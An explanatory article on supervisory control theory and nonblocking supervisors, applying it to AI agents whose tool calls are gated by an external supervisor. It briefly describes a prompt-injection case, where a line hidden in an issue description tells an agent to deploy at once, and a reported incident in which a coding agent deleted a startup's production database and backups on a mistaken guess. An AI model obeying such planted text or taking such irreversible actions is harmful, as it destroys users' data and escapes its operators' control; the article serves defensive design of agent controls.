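# Nonblocking supervisors: keeping a way back open in discrete-event control and for AI agents

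## What a nonblocking supervisor is

A nonblocking supervisor is a rule, usually running as a program, that keeps a system from getting stuck. At each moment, it works only by forbidding some of the steps the system could take next, so that from any state the system reaches, some permitted sequence of steps still leads to a state the designer chose in advance, such as a finished job or a safe resting position. The idea comes from supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering that Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s. Its textbook examples are factory machines, communication networks and warehouse vehicles. Researchers have recently applied it to AI agents, which act on the world by calling software tools.

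### A machine with three states

The theory deals with discrete-event systems. In their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham use the term for a system that changes state only when abrupt events occur, at times that may be unpredictable. Examples of such events are a customer joining a queue, a network losing a packet, or a machine breaking. The basic theory ignores clock time and models only the order of events.

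Their first worked example is a machine with three states: Idle, Working and Down. It begins at Idle. A start (α) takes it from Idle to Working. A finish (β) returns it from Working to Idle, and a break (λ) takes it from Working to Down. A repair (μ) returns it from Down to Idle.

In control engineering, the plant is the system as it behaves before any supervision. Ramadge and Wonham write it as G, an automaton with five parts: a set of states Q, a set of events Σ, an initial state q₀, a set Qm of marked states, and a transition function δ that takes a state and an event and gives the next state. For example, δ(Idle, α) = Working. The function is partial, meaning that some pairs of state and event have no value. δ(Idle, μ) is undefined because an idle machine has nothing to repair.

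A finite sequence of events is a string, and the empty string, in which nothing has happened yet, is ε. Applying δ one event at a time extends it from single events to strings. The generated language of the plant is then the set of all strings it can produce from its initial state:

L(G) = { s : δ(q₀, s) is defined }

For the machine this comes to

L(G) = (αβ + αλμ)\*(ε + α + αλ)

where the plus sign means "or" and the star means "any number of times, including none". In words: the machine runs through any number of full cycles, each of them either start–finish or start–break–repair, and after that it has done nothing further, or has started, or has started and broken. Whenever a string belongs to L(G), so does every prefix of it (every initial part), since the plant cannot produce a history without passing through the earlier stages of that history.

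The marked language keeps only the strings that end in a marked state:

Lm(G) = { s in L(G) : δ(q₀, s) is in Qm }

Ramadge and Wonham mark Idle, which gives Lm(G) = (αβ + αλμ)\*, the completed work cycles. Marking a state records that a history ending there counts as complete, though the machine need not stop there. The designer decides what counts as complete. Cai (2024), in *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, models an office printer that behaves almost exactly like this machine, and marks both its idle and its working state because the printer is in good order in either.

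### What a supervisor may do

To add control, the theory splits events into controllable events (Σc), which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable events (Σu), which it cannot influence. The survey's examples of uncontrollable events are machine breakdowns and lost packets. In the three-state machine, we treat start and repair as controllable, and finish and break as uncontrollable.

A supervisor is a function f that assigns to each history s in L(G) a set f(s) of events that may come next. The one restriction is that f(s) must always contain all of Σu. The plant running under the supervisor is the closed loop, and two clauses fix its language L(G, f):

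- ε belongs to L(G, f).
- If s belongs to L(G, f), then s followed by an event σ belongs to it exactly when σ is in f(s) and the plant itself could produce σ after s.

The completed histories of the closed loop are the plant's completed histories that can still occur under supervision, Lm(G, f) = Lm(G) ∩ L(G, f). Supervision can therefore remove histories but not add them, and it cannot make a state count as complete if the designer did not mark it.

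When f allows a start, the machine may start, or it may stay at Idle for any length of time. After a start, the supervisor must allow both finish and break, and the plant determines which one happens. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, a short history of the field, explain that the theory uses the word "supervisor" because a "controller" conventionally forces things to happen, while a supervisor only disables events. They add that a modeller can represent forcing within the theory where an application needs it, but it is not part of the basic apparatus.

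### Nonblocking, defined twice

One way to define nonblocking is in terms of states. A state is reachable if some string leads to it from the initial state, and coreachable if some string leads from it to a marked state. An automaton is nonblocking if every reachable state is coreachable. Cai explains the motive, which is that the system should have a path to a marked state wherever it goes.

Ramadge and Wonham's survey instead defines the property in terms of strings. The plant is nonblocking if every string in L(G) is a prefix of some string in Lm(G), which means that every history can be extended to a completed one.

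The two definitions are equivalent. Suppose every reachable state is coreachable, and take any string s in L(G). It leads to a reachable state q, which is therefore coreachable, so some string t leads from q to a marked state. Then s followed by t is in Lm(G), and s is a prefix of it. Conversely, suppose every string in L(G) is a prefix of one in Lm(G), and take any reachable state q. Some string s leads to q, and s followed by some string t is in Lm(G). Because δ gives only one next state for each state and event, s always leads to q, so t must lead from q to a marked state. Hence q is coreachable.

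The three-state machine passes both tests. Nothing is left to do in Idle, a finish completes the cycle from Working, and a repair completes it from Down.

A supervisor is nonblocking when the closed loop has this property, that is, when every string in L(G, f) is a prefix of one in Lm(G, f). The state-based definition also applies, provided that a state of the closed loop includes the supervisor's memory as well as the plant's state. The memory matters because a supervisor's decisions depend on the history of events, so they may differ between two visits to the same plant state. An example below depends on this.

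Both definitions concern only what can happen. A machine that breaks in every cycle and never finishes a job is still nonblocking, because repair always returns it to Idle. A machine that its operators leave Down forever is also nonblocking, because they could repair it.

### Deadlock and livelock

A system can fail to be nonblocking in two ways. The simpler is deadlock, in which the system reaches an unmarked state where no event is possible. Cai's printer example shows how this can happen. The printer is idle, working or broken, and a "fix" event returns it from broken to idle. Cai then adds a "dump" event that leads from broken to a new unmarked state, Junk, which no event leaves. After the history start, breakdown, dump, the printer can't reach a marked state.

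A deadlock in this sense can occur only in an unmarked state. If the printer were at idle with no event possible, it would not be deadlocked, because idle is marked and the history that led there is already complete.

For a livelock, replace Junk by two states, Booting and Error, and give the printer these transitions:

- Broken to Booting, by the event "reset"
- Booting to Error, by the event "fail"
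- Error to Booting, by the event "reset"

After someone presses reset, the printer boots, fails, and boots again without end. Some event is always possible, so a check for deadlock would not detect the problem. Neither Booting nor Error is coreachable, so no history that enters them counts as complete. This is livelock, which is harder to notice in practice than deadlock because the system still appears to be working.

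In both examples the broken state is coreachable, because "fix" is still available there. The printer becomes trapped only at the next step, when someone dumps or resets it, so a supervisor that can disable those two events can prevent this.

### Safe supervisors that trap the system

Suppose the machine must never start again once it has broken down. A crude way to enforce this is to use a supervisor that disables every repair. The closed loop then has the language (αβ)\*(ε + α + αλ). No start ever follows a break, so the supervisor is safe. It is also blocking, because after a break the machine is Down and the supervisor disables repair, the only event that could move it out of that state.

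A better supervisor allows the repair and refuses every start after it. Its closed loop has the language (αβ)\*(ε + α + αλ + αλμ), which also obeys the rule, and the plant can now get back to Idle after any history. This supervisor allows the first start but refuses one after the repair, although the plant is at Idle both times. A supervisor that depended only on the plant's current state would have to make the same choice both times, so the definition makes f a function of histories.

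Safety and nonblocking are therefore separate requirements, and the literature lists them separately. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025), a paper on supervisors for large systems, lists three properties that a computed supervisor has by construction: it meets all the modelled requirements, it restricts only controllable events, and it can always reach a marked state.

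The freezing supervisor also shows that refusing more events does not always protect the machine more. Refusing everything is harmless when the machine is at Idle but leaves it stranded when it is Down. A supervisor that refuses the first start is safe and nonblocking, since the machine never leaves its marked state, but it is useless. Wonham and colleagues recall that this trivial solution led the founders to ask for as much freedom as the requirements permit, and the theory includes a method for computing the supervisor that refuses least.

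Sometimes, though, the useless supervisor is the only nonblocking one. If the model has no repair event, nothing leads out of Down. The break is uncontrollable, so a supervisor can't prevent it once the machine is Working, and to be nonblocking it has to disable every start. Anyone who finds this too restrictive must change the plant rather than the supervisor, for instance by providing a way to repair the machine.

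### Where the theory came from

According to Wonham and colleagues, control theory around 1980 was mature for systems described by differential equations but did not cover discrete-event systems. People who worked on factories, databases or traffic used simulation, queueing models and Petri nets (diagrams in which tokens move between places). They designed their control logic by hand, using trial and error and informal checks, and often did not clearly separate the controller from the thing it controlled. In 1982, Ramadge and Wonham first proposed separating the two, modeling both as finite automata, and computing the supervisor from the plant model and the requirements.

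The reception ranged from indifference to hostility. Computer scientists thought using finite automata was trivial, and control engineers thought it was irrelevant. An anonymous reviewer for a leading journal wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". A third journal finally accepted the main paper as a contribution to optimal control.

Two papers from 1987 became the foundation of supervisory control theory. Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* reduced whether a suitable supervisor exists to a search for the largest "controllable" language within the legal one. A language is controllable if no uncontrollable event can take the plant outside it. Wonham and Ramadge's *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* then showed that this largest language can be computed in a finite number of steps whenever finite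 automata can describe the plant and the requirements.

### Why it bears on AI agents

An AI agent built on a large language model acts by proposing tool calls, such as running a command, deleting a file or deploying a release. The software around the model can execute or refuse each call. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) put a supervisor in that software. The agent's tool calls are controllable events, while tool results and human decisions on the agent's approval requests are uncontrollable.

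Their running example is an agent that plans a software patch, runs tests and a security scan, obtains human approval and deploys the release. An attacker hides a line in the issue description telling the agent to deploy at once. The line is meant to manipulate the language model's judgement, so if that judgement is the only safeguard and the model complies, the release goes live and nobody can take it back. A supervisor outside the model refuses the deployment because the approval has not yet happened, and it does not need to recognise the attack to do so.

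In the classical theory, when the supervisor refuses a factory machine's event, the event does not occur. An agent also receives the refusal as an error message and may propose the same call again or a different one. Gu and Zhu account for the overhead of these retries. Retrying gives the agent no new powers as long as every action has to pass the same check before it reaches the tools.

For such an agent, what a nonblocking supervisor guarantees depends on which states the designer marks. Gu and Zhu call a supervisor nonblocking if a run under it can always be finished, but an agent can finish its run by doing something irreversible. To keep the agent's actions recoverable, the designer has to mark a safe state, such as the previous release running or the customer data in place, and require that this state stay reachable.

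An incident in April 2026 shows why one would want this and what it would take. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that supplies software to car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and one call to the cloud provider Railway. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so the call also removed the ordinary means of restoring it. The company fell back on a three-month-old copy and began to reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar loss, though the outlet hedges the claim.

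In the terms of the theory, the deletion at PocketOS was a controllable event that led to a state with no "restore" event available. A supervisor with the intact database as its marked state would have prevented the call, but only if its model of the plant included the fact that the backups shared a volume with the data. When asked afterwards to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. A supervisor computed from a model with the same mistake would have allowed the call.

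## Modelling the system and choosing the states to keep reachable

Before anyone can compute a supervisor, a designer has to list the events, divide them into those the supervisor can refuse and those it can't, list the forbidden states, and choose the marked states. The computation does not correct mistakes in any of these.

Take an agent that changes a live system, say a database, and can take a snapshot of it beforehand. The model has four states:

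- H (home): the system is as it was, and no snapshot exists.
- A: a snapshot exists, and nothing has changed yet.
- B: the change is in force, and the snapshot still exists.
- C: the change is in force, and the snapshot is gone.

Five events connect them:

| Event | From | To | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | H | A | controllable |
| discard | A | H | controllable |
| apply | A | B | controllable |
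| restore | B | H | controllable |
| expire | B | C | uncontrollable |

The system starts at H. Restoring puts the old version back and uses up the snapshot, so it leads to H, not A. No event leaves C.

### Listing the events

Which events to list depends on the model's level of detail. In *Modeling guidelines for component-based supervisory control synthesis*, Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues recommend modelling at the level of the control hardware's inputs and outputs, based on their work on large infrastructure. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is the tool interface, with one event for each kind of call and one for each kind of result.

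By that standard the snapshot model is coarse. Its apply event always succeeds immediately, whereas a real database migration takes time and may fail halfway. A finer model would have a controllable start followed by two uncontrollable outcomes, much like the three-state machine with its start, finish and break. The coarse version will do if the tool guarantees that a change happens completely or not at all. Otherwise, merging the call and its outcome into one controllable event wrongly treats the outcome as something the supervisor can control.

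The model also has no apply event at H. This is correct if the tool rejects any change that does not name a snapshot. If the tool accepts such a change, the plant needs a transition from H straight to C, and the supervisor has to enforce the rule "take a snapshot first". Goorden and colleagues distinguish the plant model, which describes what the system can do, from the requirements, which describe what it may do. If a designer writes a rule into the plant as though it were a physical fact, the supervisor will have no instruction to refuse calls that break the rule, because those calls cannot happen in the model.

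For a system with many parts, their first guideline is to model independent components separately. Their example is a factory robot with four possible positions along each of two axes and four orientations. A single model of the robot has 64 states, and the rule that it may move in a direction only when facing that way requires a list of twelve states for just one direction. Three models of four states each describe the same behaviour, and the rule then depends only on the orientation. Software can join these models by synchronous composition, in which each component moves alone on its own events and components that share an event move together on it. A joint state is marked only if every component is in a marked state.

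Components that look independent may depend on each other because of how they are physically arranged, and Goorden and colleagues advise modelling that relationship explicitly. At PocketOS, the live data and the backups shared a volume, so modelling them separately would have shown a way back that did not exist.

### Deciding what a supervisor can refuse

For each event, the designer has to ask whether the supervisor could stop it just before it happens. Eclipse's *Module 3.2*, part of a course on the modelling language CIF, says that actuator commands are generally controllable and sensor readings generally uncontrollable. Its example is a machine with a button that starts a motor. The supervisor can't stop the operator from pressing the button, but it can keep the motor off while the button is down, for instance because a sensor has detected someone standing too close. Gu and Zhu similarly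 treat tool calls as controllable and tool results as uncontrollable.

The rule of thumb doesn't settle every case. In Ramadge and Wonham's example, a cat and a mouse are in a maze of five rooms, where each door admits only one of the two animals. The supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. Going through that door is the same kind of event as going through any other, and only the maze's construction makes it uncontrollable. Whether snapshot expiry is controllable likewise depends on the installation. If the storage provider deletes snapshots on a timer, expire is uncontrollable. If a snapshot lasts until someone calls a delete function, and every such call passes through the supervisor, it is controllable.

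Suppose the designer classifies expire as controllable, although the provider's timer runs regardless. The computed supervisor can then allow the change and disable expire in B, which keeps H reachable in the model. In operation, the snapshot expires anyway. Checks against the model can't reveal the mistake, because the model is consistent and the supervisor passes them all. The mistake shows only when the logs record an event that the supervisor had disabled, and by then the system may be in C. The same problem occurs if the agent has a second route to an effect, such as a command line with its own database password, because refusing the tool call then doesn't prevent the change.

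The opposite mistake does less harm and is noticed sooner. If the designer classes the apply event as uncontrollable and marks only H, the supervisor has to refuse the snapshot, because in the model nothing can stop the change once the snapshot exists. Anyone who tries the supervisor will notice that it refuses a harmless step. It is therefore safer to class an event as uncontrollable when the designer is unsure whether the supervisor can refuse it.

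That advice concerns events that might do damage. It doesn't help when the way back includes an uncontrollable event, because nonblocking requires only that the event could happen. A human's approval, for example, is uncontrollable because the supervisor can't prevent it, but the supervisor can't make it happen either.

### Forbidding states

A designer should forbid states that do harm as soon as the system enters them. In the maze, the cat and the mouse must never be in the same room, which rules out five of the 25 joint states. Other states do harm only if the system stays in them. The Down state of the three-state machine is an example, and forbidding it would mean never starting the machine. It is better to leave such a state unmarked, so that the system may pass through it as long as a way out remains.

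Engineers often find it easier to state a condition on an action than to list bad states. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, 2020) uses rules of the form "σ needs C", where σ is an event and C is a condition on the plant's state. The rule deletes σ from every state where C is false. If the tool accepted changes without a snapshot, the rule "apply needs A" would exclude them. σ can also be an uncontrollable event, but such rules need more care. For example, a rule that the snapshot must not expire while the change is in force would delete expire from B. A supervisor cannot do that directly, so it can obey the rule only by keeping the system out of B.

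If a designer forbids too little, the supervisor lets the harm happen. Forbidding too much tends to produce a useless supervisor that disables every controllable event, or no supervisor at all.

Nothing is forbidden in the snapshot model. C is not harmful in itself, since the database's owner may want a permanent change. The marking alone therefore determines whether the system may end there.

### Choosing the marked states

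Sources differ in how they describe the states to mark. Goorden and colleagues describe them as a final state or a safe mode of operation, and Eclipse as stable states or "safe havens", such as a car that is off and empty. In the maze, Ramadge and Wonham mark only the joint state in which both animals are in the rooms where they started. None of these descriptions settles which states to mark in the snapshot model, and different choices lead to quite different guarantees.

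If only H is marked, nonblocking means that the system can always return to where it began, a property known as reversibility. *A structural approach to the nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Feng, Cai and Wonham, 2009) lists reversibility among the practical properties that can be formulated as nonblocking. The unsupervised plant fails the test because C is reachable and nothing leads out of it. An acceptable supervisor must therefore keep the system from reaching C by any route, even if someone wants it to. This suits an agent whose work someone else will review before it becomes permanent, but not one whose job is to retire an old database for good, because the supervisor cannot distinguish a wanted irreversible act from an unwanted one. The owner will discover the problem when the supervisor stops the job.

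**Marking H and C.** The plant is now nonblocking without any supervisor, because discard leads from A to H, restore leads from B to H, and C is itself marked. But this guarantees only that the system can always reach H or C, and after an expiry it can reach only C, so return is no longer guaranteed. Gu and Zhu's terminal markings, the states in which an agent's run counts as finished, are similar in that they are closed under further events, so a finished run stays finished.

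As this second marking shows, adding a marked state can only make nonblocking easier to satisfy, because the system only needs to be able to reach one marked state, and every path that led to one before still does. If every state is marked, the property is trivial. A missing mark is soon noticed because the supervisor refuses something unexpectedly, but a surplus mark tends to go unnoticed because it makes the supervisor more permissive. It therefore helps to check whether it would be acceptable for the system to stay in each marked state forever, since nonblocking allows that.

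Marking a "stopped and handed to a human" state can make the nonblocking requirement too weak, even though it looks like a natural safe state for an agent. If we add a marked state S and a controllable event "hand over" that leads to it from each of the other four states, the plant is nonblocking again. But an agent can then satisfy the requirement by handing over immediately and achieving nothing, or by letting the snapshot expire with a faulty change in force and then handing over the result.

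The second defect arises because S merges situations that the designer wants to treat differently. If four states replace S, one for a handover from each of H, A, B and C, the designer can mark the state for H and leave the state for C unmarked. The snapshot can also expire after a handover from B, so the model needs an expire event there too. The first defect is harder to remove, because a supervisor only forbids events and no marking can make an agent do useful work. The designer can only require that useful work remain possible, and that takes a second requirement alongside the first.

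### Ways back that should not count

Because the handover event is available in every state, it hides states that would block without it. Malik and Leduc's *Generalised Nonblocking* describes the same effect in a board game. The designer marks the states in which a player has won or the game is drawn, so nonblocking means that the game can always end. Then the designer adds a reset event that returns the game to its start from any position. The model is now nonblocking as long as the game can end from its first position, even if players could never finish from some other positions without a reset.

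Ware and Malik show how this affects a computed supervisor in *Supervisory Control with Progressive Events*. A supervisor meant to keep a computer player from losing may allow moves that make defeat inevitable, because someone could still press reset. Their second example is a manufacturing cell that makes two types of product, and the user sets a switch to choose which type is delivered. The standard supervisor lets the machine make either type regardless of the switch. If the robot picks up the wrong type, it holds the product until the user changes the switch. The supervisor is nonblocking only because the user might eventually choose the type that the machine has already made.

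Their remedy is to divide the events a second time, into progressive and non-progressive ones, regardless of whether a supervisor can refuse them. A system is nonblocking with progressive events if every history can be extended to a completed one using progressive events alone. Non-progressive events may still occur, but they no longer count as a means of reaching completion. The designer would class the game's reset and the user's switch as non-progressive. Checking the property is no harder than before, because the usual backward search from the marked states now follows only progressive events.

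An agent's designer might need this to model recovery by hand, which PocketOS attempted with its lost bookings. Suppose the designer adds an uncontrollable event "rebuild" from C to H to the snapshot model. With H marked, the plant passes the ordinary test without a supervisor, and the snapshot may expire freely because people could always rebuild the data by hand. If rebuild is non-progressive, C fails the test again. The model still shows that people can rebuild the data, but the supervisor can't rely on weeks of someone's labour.

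### Demanding several things at once

A single set of marked states often can't express what the designer wants. Malik and Leduc illustrate this with the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about shared resources. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If the designer marks the state in which all of them are thinking, a system in which nobody ever eats would still count as nonblocking. Marking the state in which all five are eating doesn't work either, because there are too few forks to reach it. The designer wants five separate guarantees, one for each philosopher, that he can always reach a state in which he eats.

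De Queiroz, Cury and Wonham (2005), in *Multitasking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, extended supervisory control to requirements of this kind. Instead of a single mark, each state carries a set of colours, possibly empty, and each colour stands for one class of task. Write χ(q) for the colours of state q. The language of a colour b collects the histories that complete a task of that class:

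L_b(G) = { s in L(G) : b is in χ(δ(q₀, s)) }

The plant is strongly nonblocking with respect to a set of colours B if, for every b in B, every string in L(G) is a prefix of some string in L_b(G). In terms of states, the plant must be able to reach a state of each colour in B from every reachable state, though possibly by different paths and at different times.

The snapshot model is still nonblocking when H and C are both marked in the ordinary way. If H has the colour "home" and C has the colour "done", the model is not strongly nonblocking, because "home" is unreachable from C. No supervisor can fix this, because "home" is lost once the system reaches C, and "done" is unreachable if the supervisor keeps the system out of C. The two colours together require a change that is both final and reversible. A designer who only wants the change to be in force can put "done" on B instead. Those requirements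 are consistent, though the expiry could still cut off the way from B back to H.

*Hierarchical and Decentralized Multitasking Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Schmidt, de Queiroz and Cury, 2007) restates the method and applies it to a factory cell from the earlier work. Eight devices assemble two products, A and B. If the designer marked the completion of either product, a cell that could no longer make B would still be nonblocking as long as it could make A. Giving each product its own colour prevents this. The specification uses eight colours in all, and the others require, among other things, that it must always remain possible to empty the buffers and to run the lathe and the mill at the same time. The plant has 3,456 states, and the single supervisor that meets every requirement has 45,504.

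As in the one-colour theory, a least restrictive supervisor exists, and the time needed to compute it grows polynomially with the number of states in the model. Each additional colour adds to the computation, so in *Redundant Tasks in Multitasking Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Schmidt and Cury (2009) looked for conditions under which a designer can drop a colour without changing the result.

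De Queiroz and colleagues also examine reversibility as an alternative. If the system can always return to its initial state, and every task is reachable from there, then every task is reachable from everywhere. For an agent, this suggests a simple procedure: mark only H, compute the supervisor, and then check that the closed loop can still do the job at least once. Reversibility is a stricter requirement than strong nonblocking. A system with a one-time installation step can keep all its tasks available forever even if it can never return to its state before installation.

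Malik and Leduc's generalised nonblocking lets the modeller choose which states must have a way back. These states are labelled α, and the states to be reached are labelled ω, as before. A system is (α, ω)-nonblocking if, from every reachable state labelled α, some string leads to a state labelled ω. If every state carries α, this is ordinary nonblocking. If fewer do, it is weaker than ordinary nonblocking for the same ω, because it requires nothing of the remaining states. For example, the snapshot model passes with α on B alone and ω on H, but this shows only that the system can go back while the snapshot exists.

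The extra label lets a designer require that return stay possible up to a certain point and no further. Suppose the designer adds a state D, in which the owner has accepted the change for good, and a controllable event "accept" that leads to D from both B and C. If H and D are marked in the ordinary way, to require that the system can always end up either restored or accepted, C now passes because someone could still accept the change there. It passes even though the owner's snapshot has expired and the owner has no alternative to accepting. If the designer instead puts α on every state except D, and ω on H, return must remain possible until someone accepts the change. C then fails because it leads only to D, and D is exempt.

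Malik and Leduc show how to translate such a requirement into ordinary nonblocking, but their translation multiplies the number of states by a factor proportional to the number of states labelled α. Checking the requirement directly takes no more effort than the ordinary check.

### Effects the model leaves out

All these properties concern states of the model, and a state of the model is a summary of the world. After take, apply and restore, the snapshot model is back at H, but the database may not be as it would have been without the change. If customers placed orders while the change was in force, restoring the snapshot erased them. If the new version sent emails or charged cards, those effects remain. The model has no events for these orders, emails or charges, so histories with and without them end in the same state. A supervisor that guarantees a way back to H therefore guarantees nothing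 about them.

The guarantee covers such an effect only if the designer includes it in the model. For emails, it is enough to add a second component with two states, "none sent" and "sent", and a controllable send event that leads from the first to the second and has no reverse. If the designer marks only "none sent", the joint model is in a marked state only when the database is at H and no email has been sent. A nonblocking supervisor must then prevent every email. If that is too strict, the designer can also mark "sent", which means accepting that emails are not recoverable.

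## Computing the least restrictive supervisor

Once a designer has classified the events and chosen the forbidden and marked states, a program can compute the supervisor. The program starts with the states that are not forbidden and deletes those that no acceptable supervisor could let the system enter. When no more states need to be deleted, the supervisor keeps the system in the remaining states by refusing the controllable events that lead out of them.

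### The algorithm

Apart from the forbidden states, the program deletes states for two reasons. A state is *exposed* if an uncontrollable event leads from it to a deleted state, because the supervisor could not prevent that event. A state is *stranded* if the system can't get from it to a marked state by way of the remaining states. The steps are:

1. Delete every forbidden state.
2. Delete every exposed state.
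3. Delete every stranded state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither deletes anything.
5. If the initial state is gone, report that no supervisor can meet the requirements. Otherwise, in each remaining state, allow all uncontrollable events and exactly those controllable events that lead to a remaining state.

In pseudocode, with K for the set of remaining states:

```
K := all states that are not forbidden
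repeat
    old := K
    K := K without the states from which some
         uncontrollable event leads outside K
    R := the marked states in K
    repeat
        add to R every state in K from which
        some event leads into R
    until R stops growing
    K := R
until K = old

if the initial state is not in K:
    report that no supervisor exists
else, in each state q in K, allow:
    every uncontrollable event
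    every controllable event that leads from q into K
```

The inner loop searches backwards from the marked states. It collects the states one event away from a marked state, then those two events away, and so on. Any state in K that it never collects is stranded. The search follows both controllable and uncontrollable events, since nonblocking requires only that some sequence of events could lead to a marked state.

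The resulting supervisor is safe because the system starts in K and cannot leave it. No state in K is exposed, and the supervisor disables every controllable event that leads out. It is nonblocking because every state in K has a path to a marked state within K, and the supervisor allows every step of it. It also restricts the system as little as possible, because the program deletes only states that every safe nonblocking supervisor must avoid.

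Wonham and Ramadge first described the computation in terms of languages. Their solution is the largest fixpoint of a monotone operator Ω. A fixpoint is a language that Ω leaves unchanged, and "monotone" means that a larger input never gives a smaller output. They start with the legal language, K₀ = L, and apply the operator repeatedly, K_{j+1} = Ω(K_j), until the language stops changing. In the state-based version, one round of steps 2 and 3 corresponds to one application of Ω.

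Other formulations keep track of the deleted states instead. *Synthesis of Orchestrations and Choreographies* (2019), which applies supervisory control to coordinating software services, starts with a small set of bad states and enlarges it until no more states qualify. The final set is therefore a least fixpoint, but it gives the same supervisor as shrinking the set of good states.

### The snapshot model with one marked state

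The four states of the snapshot model are H (home), A (snapshot taken), B (change in effect, snapshot still there) and C (change in effect, snapshot gone). Suppose H is the only marked state and the event "expire" is uncontrollable because the storage provider's timer triggers it.

No state is forbidden, so K starts with all four. On the first pass no state is exposed, because the program has not deleted any yet. C is stranded because no event leaves it, so the program deletes it. A and B stay, because discard leads from A to H and restore leads from B to H.

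On the second pass, the program deletes B because expire leads from it to C. A can still reach H by discard, so no remaining state is cut off from H. The third pass changes nothing, so H and A remain. The supervisor allows take at H and discard at A, and refuses apply at A.

So the agent may take and discard snapshots as often as it likes, but it may never change the database. The model has no clock, so expire could be the next event after apply, and a supervisor can rule that out only by refusing apply. This holds even though B has a way back and, in practice, an agent would usually restore the old version long before the snapshot expired.

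If we remove the discard event, a snapshot stays until a restore uses it up or it expires. The first two deletions are the same. But once B is gone, A has no event that leads to a remaining state, so the program deletes A too. Only H is left, with take refused, so the agent isn't allowed to do anything. The supervisor refuses even a harmless snapshot, because after taking it the agent would be in an unmarked state with no permitted way out.

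### Why the deletions have to alternate

In the version without discard, C is stranded, deleting C exposes B, and deleting B strands A. A program that ran steps 2 and 3 only once would delete only C, and its supervisor would then have to refuse expire at B, which no supervisor can do. If the program ran step 2 once more but not step 3, it would delete B but keep A, and the agent could take a snapshot that it could neither use nor discard.

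A state deleted from the model still exists in the plant, so the supervisor has to keep the system out of it by refusing events. This works only if every event that leads into it from a remaining state is controllable. Deleting a stranded state may therefore expose others, and deleting an exposed state may cut the only path from some other state to a marked one. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, give this mutual dependence as the reason the standard algorithm has to iterate.

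It also shows why step 3 looks for paths *inside what remains*. In the original plant, A can reach H without discard, by apply and then restore. But that path runs through B, which the supervisor must never let the system enter, so the supervisor can't use it.

The deletions can go as far as the initial state. Ehlers and colleagues give the example of a plant that can only produce the events u, c, u, c, in that order, where u is uncontrollable and c is controllable. Each c completes a task, so the states after the first and second c are marked. The requirement is that the run ends with the first c, so the states after the second u and the second c are forbidden. The program also deletes the state after the first c, because the supervisor cannot prevent the second u from following. The remaining states, including the initial one, can then no longer reach a marked state, so the program deletes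 them too. If the supervisor allows c after the first u, the second u may break the requirement, and if it refuses c, the plant is deadlocked.

This outcome differs from the useless supervisor of the snapshot model, where H is marked and an agent that does nothing therefore satisfies the requirements. In this plant, the initial state is unmarked and an uncontrollable first event leads out of it, so the supervisor can't keep the plant where it is.

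The repetition must end, because there are finitely many states and each round except the last deletes at least one. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) uses a similar argument for supervisors that may also force events. Its algorithm repeats nested loops, which collect the nonblocking states and the bad states, until the model stops changing. If no suitable supervisor exists, it returns an empty one.

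Gu and Zhu order the steps slightly differently. They first delete exposed states repeatedly until none is left, which gives the largest set of states in which a supervisor can keep the system safe. They then alternate between deleting stranded states and exposed states, as before. The final set is the same, but the intermediate set lets a designer tell which states must be removed for safety and which are removed only to ensure nonblocking.

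### Changing the snapshot model to get a better answer

If a computed supervisor is too restrictive, a designer can trace the deletions to find out why. In the snapshot model, the supervisor refuses apply because B was deleted. B was deleted because expire leads from it to C, and C was deleted because H can't be reached from it. The designer can break this chain at different points.

Suppose the provider lets the supervisor pin a snapshot so that it can't expire without the supervisor's permission. Expire is then controllable. The program still deletes C, but B is no longer exposed, so H, A and B all remain. The supervisor now allows the change and refuses only the expiry. The system can still always return to H, but now the agent can do some work.

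Another possibility is to mark C as well. The program then deletes nothing and the supervisor refuses nothing, but a return is no longer guaranteed.

The solutions compare as follows:

| Version of the model | Deleted, in order | Remaining | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| H marked, expire uncontrollable | C, B | H, A | apply |
| The same, without discard | C, B, A | H | take |
| H marked, expire controllable | C | H, A, B | expire |
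| H and C marked | none | H, A, B, C | nothing |

A designer can also give C a way back, for instance by keeping a second copy of the data elsewhere and adding a controllable event that restores it. If that event leads from C to H, C is no longer stranded and the program deletes nothing, even with H as the only marked state. The supervisor again refuses nothing, but now the system can return to H from every state. The second copy must survive the expiry, or the guarantee will hold only in the model.

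The extended forms of nonblocking change only step 3. The backward search leaves out events that do not count as a means of completion, such as rebuilding a database by hand. When marked states have several colours, the program deletes a state if there is any colour it cannot reach. With Malik and Leduc's α labels, the program deletes a state only if it carries the label and cannot reach a marked state, since states without the label do not need a way back.

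If H has the colour "home" and B has the colour "done", both returning and making the change must always remain possible. When expire is uncontrollable, the program deletes C and then B, as before. The agent can then no longer reach "done" from H or A, so the program deletes them too and reports that no supervisor exists. A designer is less likely to overlook this failure than the earlier result, where H was the only marked state and the program returned a supervisor that let the agent do no useful work. If the snapshot can be pinned, H, A and B remain and satisfy both requirements.

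The α labels handle a change that should eventually become permanent. Suppose again that D is the state in which the owner has accepted the change, and that every other state is labeled α. The program again deletes C, since accept leads only to D. Without pinning, B is then exposed, so apply is refused and the owner never gets a change to accept. Pinning keeps B, so the agent may make the change, the owner may accept it or have it reversed, and the snapshot stays until the change is accepted or reversed.

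### Requirements about the past

The program's supervisor bases its decisions only on the current state, but some requirements depend on the history, such as the rule that the three-state machine must never start again once it has broken down.

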